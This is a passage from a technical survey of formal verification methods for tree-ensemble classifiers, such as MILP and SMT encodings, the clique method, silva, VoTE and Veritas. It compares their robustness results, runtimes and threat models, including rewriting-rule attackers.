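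Ties can make either encoding give a wrong result. Kantchelian and colleagues define the positive class by a sum above 0, but the MILP counts a sum of exactly 0 as a changed prediction, so a tie can cause a false alarm. VeriGB's queries require the other class to have a strictly larger sum, so they could miss an attack if the classifier resolves ties in favour of that class.

Rounding can also cause errors, since SMT solvers compute exactly and the boosting program XGBoost uses 32-bit numbers. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, rounds thresholds and inputs to 32 bits before encoding them and runs every counterexample through the real model. Running the counterexamples can expose false alarms, but it can't check a proof that no counterexample exists, because such a proof provides no input to run.

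### Model sizes and timeouts in VeriGB

Einziger and colleagues tested VeriGB on three datasets. They ran the SMT solver Z3 on a 36-core machine, with a limit of 10 minutes per input.

The first dataset contains about 22,000 house sales. The models had 50 to 500 trees with depths from 3 to 10. The permitted change was 160 square feet in each of the six area features, and the predicted price was allowed to change by up to $100,000. On 200 houses, no queries timed out for models with fewer than 500 trees, but 16% timed out for models with 500.

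The other two datasets are MNIST, with handwritten digits in 10 classes, and a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The models had 20 to 100 trees with depths of up to 20. The attacker could change each pixel value by 1, 3 or 5 on a scale from 0 to 255. The table gives results for 200 MNIST images and a change of 1, where "stable" means VeriGB proved stability.

| Depth | Trees | Accuracy | Stable | Attack found | Timed out |
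|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 94.4% | 39.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 20 | 94.8% | 39.5% | 60.5% | 0% |
| 8 | 50 | 96.4% | 53.5% | 40.5% | 6% |
| 8 | 100 | 97.0% | 29% | 29.5% | 41.5% |
| 10 | 100 | 97.3% | 15% | 25% | 60% |

The most accurate model has the lowest proven share, but it may not be the least stable, because VeriGB gave no answer on 60% of the images. The model could be stable on anywhere from 15% to 75% of all the images. Timeouts can also make a model look more stable against a stronger attacker. For 50 trees of depth 8, the proven share rose from 40% to 42.5% when the permitted change grew from 3 to 5, because fewer queries timed out.

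On the traffic-sign images, only 1% of queries timed out, even for large models, and 78% to 88% of the images were stable. Each traffic-sign image has 3,072 features, while each MNIST image has 784, so the number of features alone doesn't explain the timeouts.

Kantchelian and colleagues computed exact smallest attacks on XGBoost models in 2016. Those results also establish stability, because a model is stable for every k below the size of the smallest attack. Einziger and colleagues nevertheless call their later work the first to verify gradient-boosted models.

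### Finding every range that contains a violation

A single counterexample shows that a model can fail, but not where else it fails. *Formal Verification of Decision-Tree Ensemble Model and Detection of its Violating-input-value Ranges* (Sato, Kuruma and colleagues, 2019; journal version 2020) uses an SMT solver to find boxes that together contain every violating input. A developer can then filter the model's inputs and send any that fall in these boxes to other software.

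Their encoding turns each path into an implication: if x passes the tests on this path, the tree outputs this value. The user adds a property of the inputs and outputs and a range for each feature. When the solver finds a violation, the method proceeds as follows:

1. It starts a box at the violating input.
2. It asks the solver whether a thin strip next to one side of the box contains another violation. If so, it adds the strip to the box.
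3. It repeats this for every side until no strip contains a violation.
4. If the box is large, it cuts the box into pieces and discards those without violations.
5. It excludes the original box from the search and asks for a violation elsewhere. It stops when the solver proves that there are none.

The resulting boxes can contain harmless inputs, which the filter would also block. Thinner strips reduce this problem but require more calls to the solver.

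Sato and colleagues tried the method on an XGBoost model of house prices with 7 features and 100 trees of depth 3. They then added trees until the method took more than 24 hours.

| Property | Time with 100 trees | Solver calls | Trees at first timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| A living room of 7,000 or more implies a price of at least 500,000 | 1,064 s | 822 | 260 |
| The price is above 50,000 | 710 s | 1,097 | 190 |
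| The price is below 10,000,000 | 1.5 s | 1 | 330 |

The model satisfied only the third property, so checking it took a single solver call. Mapping the violations of the other two took hundreds of calls. Depth had a larger effect than the number of trees. With 100 trees, checks of the first two properties timed out at depth 5, while checking the third was still feasible at depth 14. Sato and colleagues consider the method practical for fewer than about 200 trees and depths below 5.

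These limits apply to the search for ranges and are too strict for a single query. At depth 5, the third property took 18 seconds. Kumar reports similar times for an earthquake damage model with four features and 100 trees of depth 5. A typical check of that model took under 5 seconds.

### Attackers that constraints can describe

Both kinds of solver accept any linear constraint on the altered input, so they can handle many attackers whose possible changes a norm ball can't describe. The table gives examples for a loan application with an income of 28,000.

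| Limit on the attacker | Constraint |
|---|---|
| The stated income can only go down | income′ ≤ 28,000 |
| The number of dependants is whole | dependants′ is an integer |
| Loan payments can't exceed income | payments′ ≤ income′ |
| The applicant has exactly one marital status | single′ + married′ + divorced′ = 1, each 0 or 1 |

Constraints can also express alternatives. The attacker who starts from (4,11) and can either raise x1 by 2 or lower x2 by 2 is encoded as "(x1′ = 6 and x2′ = 11) or (x1′ = 4 and x2′ = 9) or no change". This formula describes the attack set exactly, so a solver wouldn't raise the false alarm at (6,9) that a box causes. A MILP can express the same choice with an additional 0-or-1 variable.

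Restricting a feature to whole numbers can change the result even for an ordinary L∞ attacker. The example tree labels (9,8) as −1. With k = 2.5, an attacker who can use fractions raises x2 to 10.5 and gets +1. If x2 is a count, the attacker can raise it only to 10, and the tree is stable. VeriGB supports whole-number features directly.

The marital-status constraint comes from Kantchelian and colleagues, who use mutually exclusive features as an example of what their MILP can express. Without it, a solver might report an attack in which the applicant is both single and married. The constraint also means that a change of status alters two of the columns, which counts as 2 under L0. The user can make it count as 1 by giving each column a weight of one half.

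Relations between numeric features, such as payments′ ≤ income′, are easy to write in SMT but require changes to this MILP, which has no variables for the amounts. The user would have to add those variables and link them to the tests. For example, x1′ ≤ 5 + M(1 − a) forces x1′ to be at most 5 when a = 1 and has no effect when a = 0, provided M is large enough. Kantchelian and colleagues designed their encoding to avoid constants like M, which tend to slow solvers down.

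A relation like this also causes a problem for the L2 distance, which isn't linear in x′. L2 fits into the MILP only because each feature can move independently to the nearest point in its interval. If the features depend on each other, those nearest points may violate the relation, and the user needs a solver that accepts quadratic constraints. The user also needs such a solver when one feature is the ratio of two others that the attacker can both change, such as debt to income.

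The published experiments used much simpler attackers. Kantchelian and colleagues implemented the four norms and tested them on images, partly because pixels can vary independently. Einziger and colleagues used L∞ throughout, although they say that VeriGB's techniques apply to "any norm that is linear to the input", which includes L1 but not L2. A user modelling a loan applicant would therefore have to write most of the constraints in the table. Supporting rewriting rules would take even more work, because the encoding must also track how much of the budget the attacker has used.

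Data preparation can also distort the attacker model. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* encodes categories as numbers. If single is 1, married is 2 and divorced is 3, a single applicant who falsely claims to be divorced makes a larger change than a married applicant who does the same. The paper acknowledges that this encoding does not keep the categories equally far apart.

### Verification time

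The same study provides recent figures for how much computation the MILP requires. It ran SCIP, an open-source solver, on a single core with an L∞ attacker. For each of six datasets, it set the attack distance so that attacks succeed on about 10% of the inputs that an ordinary random forest classifies correctly. The experiments covered models trained with eight methods, most of them designed to make trees robust.

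The verification times of 0.1 to 1,000 seconds mentioned earlier depended largely on the dataset, but even on a single dataset the slowest method took about 100 times as long as the fastest.

The tenfold difference in time between random forests and boosted trees doesn't isolate the effect of boosting. The paper tuned the number and depth of the trees separately for each method, so the models also differed in size. In the paper's view, size alone can't explain the difference in time, but the experiments didn't compare models of equal size.

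They tested ordinary random forests with 5 to 125 trees and depths from 3 to 9. They describe verification time as growing exponentially "or with some large polynomial" in both the number of trees and their depth. Forests with a tenth as many trees were between 10 and more than 1,000 times faster to verify.

Verification can take up most of the time needed to develop a robust model. Two of the forest methods trained highly robust models quickly, but verifying those models took 10 to 100 times longer than training them. A developer who compares many settings has to repeat the verification for each one.

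The MILP can sometimes handle larger models. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to search for places where a small, steady increase in one feature flips the prediction and then flips it back. The tool usually finished within about 90 minutes on models with up to 1,000 trees, depths of up to 8 and hundreds of features. For plain robustness, the clique-based method of Chen and colleagues is faster than the MILP, but it requires the attack set to be a box.

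## Methods that reason with boxes

If every two boxes in a collection overlap, all of them share a common region, which is also a box. Most shapes lack this property. Several verifiers for tree ensembles rely on the geometry of boxes, whereas a general-purpose solver treats the tests on a path like any other constraints. These verifiers are often much faster than general-purpose solvers, but most of them are designed for attack sets that are also boxes.

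### From overlapping boxes to cliques

Chen and colleagues prove that if every two boxes in a set overlap, all the boxes share a common region. They start with a single feature, where each box is an interval. If the intervals overlap in pairs, each one overlaps the interval with the highest lower end, so each extends past that lower end. The values just above it therefore lie in all the intervals. Two boxes overlap exactly when their intervals overlap for every feature, so repeating the argument for each feature proves the result for boxes.

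This turns verification into a graph problem. Each leaf that the attacker can reach becomes a node, and an edge joins two leaves whose boxes overlap. Leaves of the same tree never overlap, so the graph has one part per tree and no edges within a part. A clique is a set of nodes in which every two are joined. With K trees, a clique has at most K nodes, one from each tree. By the box property, the leaves in a clique share a common region. Each of these leaves also overlaps the attack set, so if that set is a box, the common region contains an input that the attacker can produce. An attack then exists exactly when the leaf values in some clique of size K add up to the other prediction.

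The earlier example of three voting trees gives a small graph. The attacker can move feature 1 from 11 to any value between 9 and 13. A wrong vote counts as +1 and a correct one as −1. We suppose the third tree always votes correctly.

| Tree | Reachable leaf | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | feature 1 ≤ 10 | +1 |
| 1 | feature 1 > 10 | −1 |
| 2 | feature 1 ≤ 12 | −1 |
| 2 | feature 1 > 12 | +1 |
| 3 | only one | −1 |

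The two leaves with the value +1 don't overlap, so no edge joins them. The graph has three cliques of size 3, with sums of −1, −3 and −1. No sum is positive, so the ensemble is robust on this input.

To list the cliques, the algorithm compares the leaves of the first two trees and turns every overlapping pair into a new box with the sum of their values. It then compares these boxes with the leaves of the third tree, and so on. Each new leaf needs only one comparison with a merged box, whereas in an ordinary graph the algorithm would have to check it against every leaf already in the clique.

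For K trees with at most n leaves each and d features, Chen and colleagues bound the time for exact verification by

min{O(n^K), O((2Kn)^d)}.

The first term counts all combinations of leaves. The second comes from a theorem about graphs of boxes, but it can also be derived by counting. The trees have at most K(n − 1) thresholds, which cut the range of each feature into at most Kn intervals. The input space therefore has at most (Kn)^d cells. All inputs in a cell reach the same leaves, so at most (Kn)^d combinations can occur.

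The earlier example of 100 trees with 8 leaves each has more than 10^90 combinations (n^K), but (2Kn)^d is about 2.6 million if the data have two features. With 10 features it is about 10^32, and with 28 it is almost as large as n^K. For any fixed number of features, the time is polynomial in the size of the ensemble. This is consistent with the proof that the general problem is NP-complete, because the 3-SAT reduction needs a new feature for every variable in the formula.

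### Bounds from merging a few trees

Most datasets have too many features for a full list of cliques, so Chen and colleagues also compute an upper bound on the score that the attacker can reach. The simplest bound adds up the largest reachable leaf value of each tree. In the example, this gives 1 + 1 − 1 = +1, which is positive, so the bound can't rule out an attack. The sum includes +1 from each of the first two trees, although the attacker can't reach both of those leaves at once.

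Merging these two trees removes the impossible combination. The remaining combinations have sums of 0, −2 and 0, so the largest is 0. Adding the third tree's −1 gives −1, which proves that no attack exists. In general, the method divides the trees into groups of T, merges each group, and adds up the largest value from each. At the next level, it merges T groups at a time. The bound can only improve at each level, and it is exact once all the trees are in one group. The user can stop after any level. A negative bound proves stability, but a positive bound is inconclusive unless all the trees have been merged. To find a safe distance, the method repeats this calculation for ten values of k chosen by binary search.

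A variant looks for the best chain of leaves from the first tree to the last, requiring only neighbouring leaves to overlap. It proves the example robust without merging. But if the third tree stood between the other two, the variant would never compare the conflicting leaves, and its bound would again be +1.

The table shows results from 2019 for boosted models and L∞ attackers. HIGGS is a particle physics dataset, and diabetes is a small medical one. The last column is the distance that the clique method proved safe, divided by the exact distance of the smallest attack.

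| Dataset | Trees | Features | MILP, per input | Clique method, per input | Proven share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIGGS | 300 | 28 | 68 min | 1.29 s | 0.79 |
| Webspam | 100 | 254 | 47.2 s | 0.40 s | 0.66 |
| MNIST | 200 | 784 | 367 s | 5.14 s | 1.00 |
| Diabetes | 20 | 8 | 0.061 s | 0.018 s | 0.86 |

On webspam, the method proves safety up to only about two-thirds of the true safe distance on average. It would raise a false alarm for an attacker whose limit falls in the remaining third. The MILP averages for HIGGS and MNIST come from 50 inputs and the others from 500, so the shares for these two datasets are approximate. The chain variant raised the share on HIGGS from 0.79 to 0.82, but it took 22 seconds per input. Letting all the MILP's variables take fractional values also gives a lower bound, but a much weaker one. On HIGGS, this bound was about an eighth of the exact distance and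 took 50 minutes per input.

The attack set can be any box, because the method uses it only to remove leaves the attacker can't reach. For the loan applicant who can hide a second job, the box could let the income fall from 28,000 to 25,000 but not rise, keep the age fixed, and let the marital status take any value. This avoids the false alarm that a symmetric norm ball causes. Chen and colleagues also use boxes in which only one feature can change, to find features that can't alter a given prediction on their own. Wang and colleagues later extended the method to other norms. A plain box can't describe an attacker who can make either of two changes but not both.

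### Silva: splitting the attack set

*Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2020) presents silva, a method that starts from the attack set rather than from the leaves. It uses abstract interpretation, which analyses a program by running it on sets of values instead of single values. In silva, these sets are boxes.

Given a box, silva finds the leaves of each tree that the box can reach and works out the lowest and highest possible score of each class. It rules out a class if its highest score is below the lowest score of another. In an example from the paper, four classes have the score ranges [4, 6], [0, 2], [5, 7] and [1, 4]. The third class scores at least 5, which rules out the second and the fourth but leaves the first. The procedure is as follows:

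1. Silva starts with a box that contains the attack set.
2. If the only remaining class is the original prediction, the box is safe.
3. If silva has ruled out the original prediction, every input in the box is a counterexample. It stops and reports the box.
4. Otherwise, it splits the box along the leaves of the next tree and repeats steps 2 to 4 for each piece.

Once silva has split on every tree, each piece lies within a single leaf of every tree, so its scores are exact.

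In the example with three voting trees, the starting box runs from 9 to 13 and has a sum between −3 and +1. Splitting on the first tree gives two pieces. From 9 to 10, the first tree is wrong and the second is always correct, so the sum is −1. Above 10, the first tree is correct and the sum is between −3 and −1. The sum is negative in both pieces, so both are safe and silva stops without splitting on the second tree. It needs two boxes, while a full list of cliques has three entries, and stopping early can save far more in large ensembles.

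Silva is complete when every test divides a box into exact boxes, as any test on one feature does, and the attack set is also a box. An L∞ ball is a box, but an L1 ball isn't, so silva encloses it in the larger L∞ ball with the same radius k and can raise false alarms. For tests that add or subtract two features, Ranzato and Zanella suggest replacing boxes with octagons, which can have sides at 45 degrees, but the silva program uses only boxes.

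The published pseudocode leaves out two steps that completeness requires. When it splits a box, it keeps the whole box of each reachable leaf instead of only the part that lies inside the box being split. It also doesn't check the pieces created by the last tree. The program itself probably includes both steps, because its results later matched those of another complete verifier on identical models.

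Ties can produce a different kind of false alarm. Silva treats a tie between the original class and another class as a change of prediction. The paper's sample attack on an image of a 7 produces equal scores for 2 and 7. A deployed classifier that resolves this tie in favour of 7 would still classify the image correctly.

Ranzato and Zanella tested silva on the 10,000 test images of MNIST. The attacker could change each pixel by at most 1 on the scale from 0 to 255, which allows up to 3^784 versions of an image. The time limit per image was 1 second for the forests in the table and 60 seconds for the largest boosted model. The ± ranges cover the images on which silva ran out of time.

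| Model | Trees | Depth | Accuracy | Robust | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 25 | 25 | 96.2% | 39.3% | 29 s |
| Random forest | 50 | 5 | 85.4% | 23.6% | 812 s |
| Random forest | 50 | 25 | 96.5% | 43.0 ± 1.5% | 874 s |
| Boosted | 100 | 10 | 96.2% | 93.0% | 147 s |
| Boosted | 150 | 10 | 96.7% | 92.2 ± 0.4% | 9,459 s |

The boosted models are not more robust than the forests in general, although they look much more robust here. On Sensorless, a dataset of electric motor measurements with 48 features, the forests were usually more stable.

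A few inputs can account for much of the verification time. On Sensorless, silva verified 99.79% of the inputs for a boosted model with 25 trees in under 30 seconds each, but one input took about 23 minutes. Someone estimating the share of robust inputs can set a time limit and accept a small uncertainty, but may have to wait if they need an answer for one particular input.

### VoTE: a property checker the user can replace

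VoTE (Verifier of Tree Ensembles) separates the analysis of the model from the property under test. The first version, by Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, lists every combination of leaves that some input can reach, along with its box and output. A separate program, the property checker, then examines each result. VoTE comes with one checker for robustness and another that tests whether the outputs stay within a given range. Users can also write their own in Python. One example in the paper tests whether every class probability lies between 0 and 1.

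When VoTE splits a box in two, it explores the smaller part first, which is meant to reveal impossible combinations early. On random forests in a vehicle collision task, this was 1.3 to 2.5 times as fast as always taking the left branch first or always the right. But the number of combinations still limited the first version to small ensembles and data with few features.

The second version of VoTE, described in Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles*, avoids listing every combination. It first computes bounds on the output for the whole input box. A checker then returns "Pass" if the bounds prove the property, "Fail" if they prove a violation, and "Unsure" otherwise. If the result is "Unsure", VoTE splits the box along the leaves of one tree and repeats the process on each piece. The loop is much the same as silva's, but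 the user can replace the test that ends it.

For a forest of 25 trees with depth 15 in the collision task, the verification time fell from 1,637 seconds to 2. On MNIST, with changes limited to a 5 × 5 pixel window, the time for a forest of 50 trees with depth 5 fell from 21,041 seconds to 91. Verification of boosted models on MNIST sped up by a factor of only 1.4 to 4.9. When the attacker could change the whole image, a forest of 50 trees with depth 10 took about two hours to verify. In one of the longest experiments, a single image accounted for 34% of the time.

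In those whole-image tests, a boosted model with 50 trees of depth 10 was robust on 16% of the images, compared with 94% for a model of the same size in the silva paper. The two models had almost the same accuracy, and the attacker could change each pixel by about the same amount. When Ranzato and Zanella ran VoTE on boosted models trained with their own settings, it reported that about 92% of images were robust. The difference therefore probably comes from the training rather than the verifiers.

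The two teams also disagreed about speed. Ranzato and Zanella reported that silva was 1.7 times as fast as VoTE on a large forest and 6.6 times as fast on a large boosted model. But they trained the models for each tool separately, and only silva had a time limit for each image. In *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* (2021), VoTE's developers repeated the comparison with identical models and a limit of 60 seconds per image for both tools. They converted silva's models into VoTE's format and back, and checked that nothing had changed.

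| Model | Tool | Time | Memory | Unsolved images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, 75 trees, depth 5 | Silva | 9,710 s | 51,328 MB | 91 |
| | VoTE | 7,860 s | 68 MB | 84 |
| Boosted, 150 trees, depth 10 | Silva | 7,745 s | 34,589 MB | 73 |
| | VoTE | 6,795 s | 231 MB | 68 |

VoTE was only about 1.2 times as fast on the forest but used 755 times less memory. It follows one piece of the input space at a time through the trees, so its memory grows in proportion to the number of trees. Silva's published algorithm keeps all the pieces at once, which probably explains most of the difference in memory. Whenever both tools solved the same number of images, they reported the same number of robust ones. This suggests that the small differences in robustness that Ranzato and Zanella could not explain in the 2020 comparison came from the separately trained models.

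Low memory use makes it easier to run many analyses at once. On 32 processor cores, VoTE verified the same forest in 296 seconds instead of 7,860 and used 104 MB of memory. It timed out on 11 more images than before, perhaps because the cores interfered with one another.

VoTE accepts any box as the set of inputs, and the box's sides may be infinite. The included robustness checker uses the same limit for every feature. A user-written checker receives both the input box and the output bounds, so it can test relations between them. The 2021 paper used this for an aircraft collision avoidance system that advises pilots to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or reports that no conflict exists. One of the system's ten requirements is that if the vertical separation is large and the previous advice was a weak left turn, it must either report no conflict or repeat that advice.

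The original system consisted of 45 neural networks. The developers of VoTE trained a boosted model of 200 trees to imitate each network, after removing every training example that broke a requirement. Even so, the models failed 7 of 175 checks, 4 of them on the same requirement. Most checks took about a second, but the requirement described above took about ten minutes.

### Collecting counterexamples for intrusion detection

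In *Fast Evasion Detection & Alert Management in Tree-Ensemble-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024), Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani change VoTE's checker to continue past the first attack, where a verifier can normally stop, and collect every box in which all inputs get the wrong label. They use these boxes to detect evasion attacks on systems that classify network traffic as an attack or as harmless. An intruder might, for example, change the duration of a connection or the number of packets without affecting the attack itself.

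Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani's tool, Iceman, searches around each correctly classified example in the training and validation data and collects regions. If new traffic falls within a threshold distance of these regions, Iceman treats it as probably manipulated and can correct its label. Security staff therefore get four kinds of alert instead of two. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani report that Iceman's detection performance was at least 98% in four case studies and that it ran 5 to 115 times as fast as the leading alternative.

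Like the filter of Sato and colleagues, Iceman uses verification results to screen inputs after deployment, but it doesn't give a proof for the traffic it screens. The distance threshold is a judgement about what counts as suspicious. The algorithm also stores the collected intervals separately for each feature. Suppose one counterexample box has short connections with many packets and another has long connections with few packets. The stored intervals then also match short connections with few packets, even if the model classifies all such connections correctly.

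The search accepts separate limits for each feature, which suits network data better than a single distance limit for all of them. For example, the user can let packet counts vary widely and keep other values fixed.

### Veritas: searching for the highest score

Silva and VoTE give yes-or-no answers about a given box. Devos, Meert and Davis (2021), in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, instead look for the highest output that the attacker can reach. If the original output and this maximum are both negative, the model is stable.

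Their tool, Veritas, builds up a combination of leaves one tree at a time. A partial combination has a box, which is the overlap of its leaves, and a score with two parts:

- g, the sum of the leaf values chosen so far
- h, the sum of the largest leaf value in each remaining tree, counting only leaves that overlap the box

The sum g + h is an upper bound on every output that the partial combination can lead to. Following the A* algorithm, Veritas always extends the partial combination with the highest g + h. The first complete combination it selects has the highest possible output, because every alternative has an upper bound that is no higher.

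In the example with three voting trees, the search starts with no leaves chosen and a bound of +1. Choosing the wrong leaf in the first tree forces the second tree to vote correctly, so g + h = 1 + (−1 − 1) = −1. Choosing the correct leaf gives −1 + (1 − 1) = −1. The highest remaining bound is −1, so no attack exists and the search can stop after one step.

The highest g + h is always an upper bound on the output, so a user can stop the search at any time and still have a valid bound. A complete combination gives a lower bound on the maximum output, since any input in its box produces that combination's output. If that output has changed sign, the input is an attack. To find complete combinations sooner, Veritas also runs a search that multiplies h by a factor ε below 1. When h is positive, this favours combinations that are nearly complete.

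Devos and colleagues state that the best output is then at most 1/ε times the output found. This can fail when leaf values are negative, as they often are in boosted models. For example, suppose ε = 0.5 and a partial combination with g = −10 and h = 12 leads to an output of 2. Its reduced score is −4, so the search would first return a complete combination with an output of −3. The claimed limit would then be −6, which is below the true value of 2. This matters little in practice because Devos and colleagues prefer the upper bounds from the ordinary search.

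The 2021 experiments compared Veritas with the MILP and the clique method on boosted models. Each percentage is the proven safe distance as a share of the exact safe distance, and the time after it is the average per input. Covtype is a forestry dataset.

| Dataset | MILP (exact) | Clique method | Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIGGS | 2,640 s | 46.3%, 2.87 s | 88.1%, 1.45 s |
| Webspam | 36.2 s | 68.5%, 1.17 s | 94.7%, 1.34 s |
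| Covtype | 37.3 s | 56.9%, 2.88 s | 99.2%, 0.51 s |
| MNIST | 30.2 s | 83.5%, 4.26 s | 85.5%, 2.21 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 85.2 s | 86.8%, 0.25 s | 90.8%, 6.47 s |
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 0.66 s | 91.7%, 0.07 s | 95.1%, 1.60 s |

Veritas proved a larger share on every dataset, but it was slower than the clique method on three of these six. On the last dataset, the exact MILP was faster than Veritas, although the model had 1,000 trees. Devos and colleagues had no explanation for this.

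The MILP took 30 seconds on MNIST here and 367 seconds in the 2019 tests. The models had the same number of trees and depth, but other training settings and the hardware differed. Devos and colleagues also note that newer solvers handle the MILP better than earlier reports suggest. The roughly 3,000-fold speed-up that Chen and colleagues reported on HIGGS may therefore overstate the clique method's advantage over a current solver.

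The levels of the clique method also offer only a coarse choice between speed and accuracy. On ten inputs from covtype, two levels took 0.43 seconds on average and three took 11 seconds. With four levels, the method ran out of memory at 8 GB. Veritas never used more than 150 MB in these experiments, and the user can stop it at any time. The MILP solver also produces bounds while it runs, but they stay loose until just before the end. Stopping it once its bounds were within 20% of each other would have saved only 12 minutes out of 114 hours.

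Robustness checks are relatively easy because the attack set excludes most leaves. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020), an earlier version of the work, also tested wider boxes with random limits on ensembles of 25 to 500 trees. Veritas found the exact maximum three to five times as often as the clique method. When neither found it, Veritas usually gave much tighter bounds.

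These comparisons left out silva and VoTE because neither tool computes the distance to the nearest attack. But both can check a box of any size, so a binary search over k would have made them comparable, as it does for the clique method.

Veritas can also handle attack sets that are not boxes. The user can supply a function that rejects a partial combination if no permitted input lies in its box. If the function rejects a combination, it must also reject every extension of it. Devos and colleagues used such a function for a model that predicts the number of views of a YouTube video from the words in its title and description. The attacker could add up to a fixed number of words but not remove any, which makes it a one-directional L0 attacker. Starting from "epic" and "challenge", Veritas found that adding "album", "video" and "remix" raised the prediction by almost five orders of magnitude.

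An L1 or L2 limit also fits this scheme. The function can reject any box farther than k from x, and since boxes only shrink during the search, it will also reject all of that box's extensions. Constraints can relate features to one another, but these may be hard to check. Veritas can also search over two inputs at once and maximise the difference between their outputs, for example for two people who differ only in a protected attribute.

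Questions of this kind can reveal errors in the data as well as in the model. Devos and colleagues searched a football model for the shots from outside the penalty area that it rated most likely to score. Some of these shots were next to the corner flags. In the training data, 8 of the 11 shots from there were goals, probably because the labellers recorded a kick from the corner as a shot only if it led to a goal or a save.

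### More than two classes

The clique method and Veritas work with a single sum, so a model with more than two classes needs an extra step. Like VeriGB, the method of Chen and colleagues compares the predicted class with one other class at a time. It combines the trees of both classes into a single sum, reversing the signs of the leaf values for one class. The smallest distance over all these pairs is the distance to the nearest change of prediction, which is the right measure as long as the attacker is satisfied with any other class.

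It can give a wrong answer if the attacker wants a particular class. Suppose a loan model can reject an application, refer it to an employee, or approve it. A rejected applicant wants approval and can produce only one altered application.

| Application | Reject | Refer | Approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Altered | 0 | 4 | 1 |

The altered application scores higher for "approve" than for "reject", so comparing only these two classes counts it as a successful attack. But "refer" scores highest, so the applicant doesn't get the loan. The computed distance to the nearest approval may also be too small, because the comparison counts inputs that lead to a referral.

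The correction is to require the target class to beat every rival class on the same input. In an SMT formula, this adds one inequality per rival. A search like Veritas's can compute an upper bound on the target's lead over each rival and use the smallest bound. This is sound because the target's lead over its strongest rival can't be greater than its lead over any other.

The aircraft requirement that allows two answers raises the same problem. A violation is an input on which a third answer beats both permitted ones. Comparing the third answer with each permitted one separately might find one input on which it beats the first and another on which it beats the second, even if it never beats both on the same input. VoTE avoids this error because its checker receives the score ranges of all classes for the same box. For the loan applicant, a user could write a checker that returns "Fail" only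 if "approve" certainly wins, and "Pass" if it certainly doesn't.

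## Attackers with costs, budgets and preconditions

A loan applicant may find it easy to hide a second job, hard to forge a payslip, and impossible to change her recorded age. A box can limit each of these changes separately, but it lets the attacker make them all at once, regardless of the total time or money required. *Treant* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2019) instead describes the attacker by a list of permitted changes, each with a cost, and a budget for the whole attack. Treant is an algorithm that trains trees to withstand such attackers.

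### Rewriting rules

In this threat model, the attacker has a budget K and a set of rewriting rules. Each rule consists of:

- a feature f
- a condition [a, b] on the current value of f
- a range [δₗ, δᵤ] of amounts that the attacker may add to f
- a cost k

If the value of f lies between a and b, the attacker may add any amount in the range at a cost of k, regardless of the size of the change. The attacker may apply the rules in any order and repeat them, as long as the total cost is at most K. The attack set A(x) contains x and every input that such a sequence can produce from x.

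For census data, where the model predicts whether a person has a high income, Calzavara and colleagues wrote six rules.

| Permitted change | Cost |
|---|---|
| From "never worked" to "works without pay" | 1 |
| From divorced or separated to never married | 1 |
| From any occupation to "other service" | 1 |
| Education down by one level | 20 |
| Capital gain up by at most $2,000 | 50 |
| Working week up by at most 4 hours | 100 |

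The experiments used budgets of 30, 60, 90 and 120. With a budget of 30, a person can tell all three of the lowest-cost lies and drop one level of education, for a total cost of 23. Only the budget of 120 allows a change in working hours.

A weighted distance could reproduce some of these costs, but not the one-way changes or the preconditions. For example, a divorced person can claim never to have married, but a married person can't. Rules also avoid the problem of unevenly spaced category codes. A rule with the precondition [3, 3] and the range [−2, −2] turns divorced (3) into single (1) at a cost that doesn't depend on the gap between the codes.

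The attacker must meet a rule's condition each time they apply it, so the size of the steps can matter. Suppose a rule raises a feature by up to 1 if its value is between 5 and 10, and the value is now 9.5. Taking the largest possible step brings the value to 10.5, where the rule no longer applies, but adding 0.5 first and then 1 brings it to 11. A verifier that considered only the largest steps would miss this attack and be unsound.

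A rule's condition can refer only to the feature that the rule changes, so the rules can't express the requirement that loan payments stay below income, which is easy to write as a constraint for an SMT solver. A rule also can't change two features in one step. If each marital status has its own 0-or-1 column, changing status takes two rule applications, and the attack set also includes the intermediate results, in which the applicant has two marital statuses or none.

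### The attack set in a worked example

In their paper on TreeCert, which uses the same threat model, Calzavara and colleagues give the attacker of the example tree a budget of 10 and two rules:

- r1 lowers x1 by up to 1 for a cost of 5, if x1 is between 0 and 10.
- r2 raises x2 by up to 1 for a cost of 4, if x2 is between 5 and 10.

The attacker starts from (6,8). Using r1 n₁ times and r2 n₂ times stays within the budget if 5n₁ + 4n₂ ≤ 10. Six combinations satisfy this, and three of them leave too little of the budget to use r1 or r2 again.

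| Uses of r1 | Uses of r2 | Cost | Inputs within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 10 | [4,6] × {8} |
| 1 | 1 | 9 | [5,6] × [8,9] |
| 0 | 2 | 8 | {6} × [8,10] |

Both conditions hold at every step. The other three combinations produce no new attacks, because a rule may also add 0. The attack set is therefore the union of these three boxes, two of which are line segments.

The tree labels (6,8) as −1. The attacker can change the label to +1 by lowering x1 to 5, which takes one use of r1 and costs 5. Raising x2 doesn't work, because two uses reach exactly 10 and the label changes only above 10. The tree is therefore unstable at (6,8) for any budget of 5 or more, including the example's budget of 10.

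The smallest single box around the attack set is [4,6] × [8,10], which also contains (4,10), a point that would cost 18. This makes no difference on the example tree, where one kind of change is enough to flip the label. It would matter for a tree that outputs +1 only if x1 ≤ 5 and x2 > 9. An attacker starting at (6,8) would need one use of r1 and two of r2, for a total cost of 13. That is over budget, so the tree is stable, but a verifier that used the enclosing box would wrongly report an attack.

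### Listing representative attacks

The three boxes contain infinitely many inputs, but the model gives the same output to all inputs that lie on the same side of every threshold. Calzavara and colleagues therefore list one representative for each group of inputs that the model can't tell apart:

1. Start with x and the full budget.
2. For each rule that applies and is affordable, compute the interval of values it can produce.
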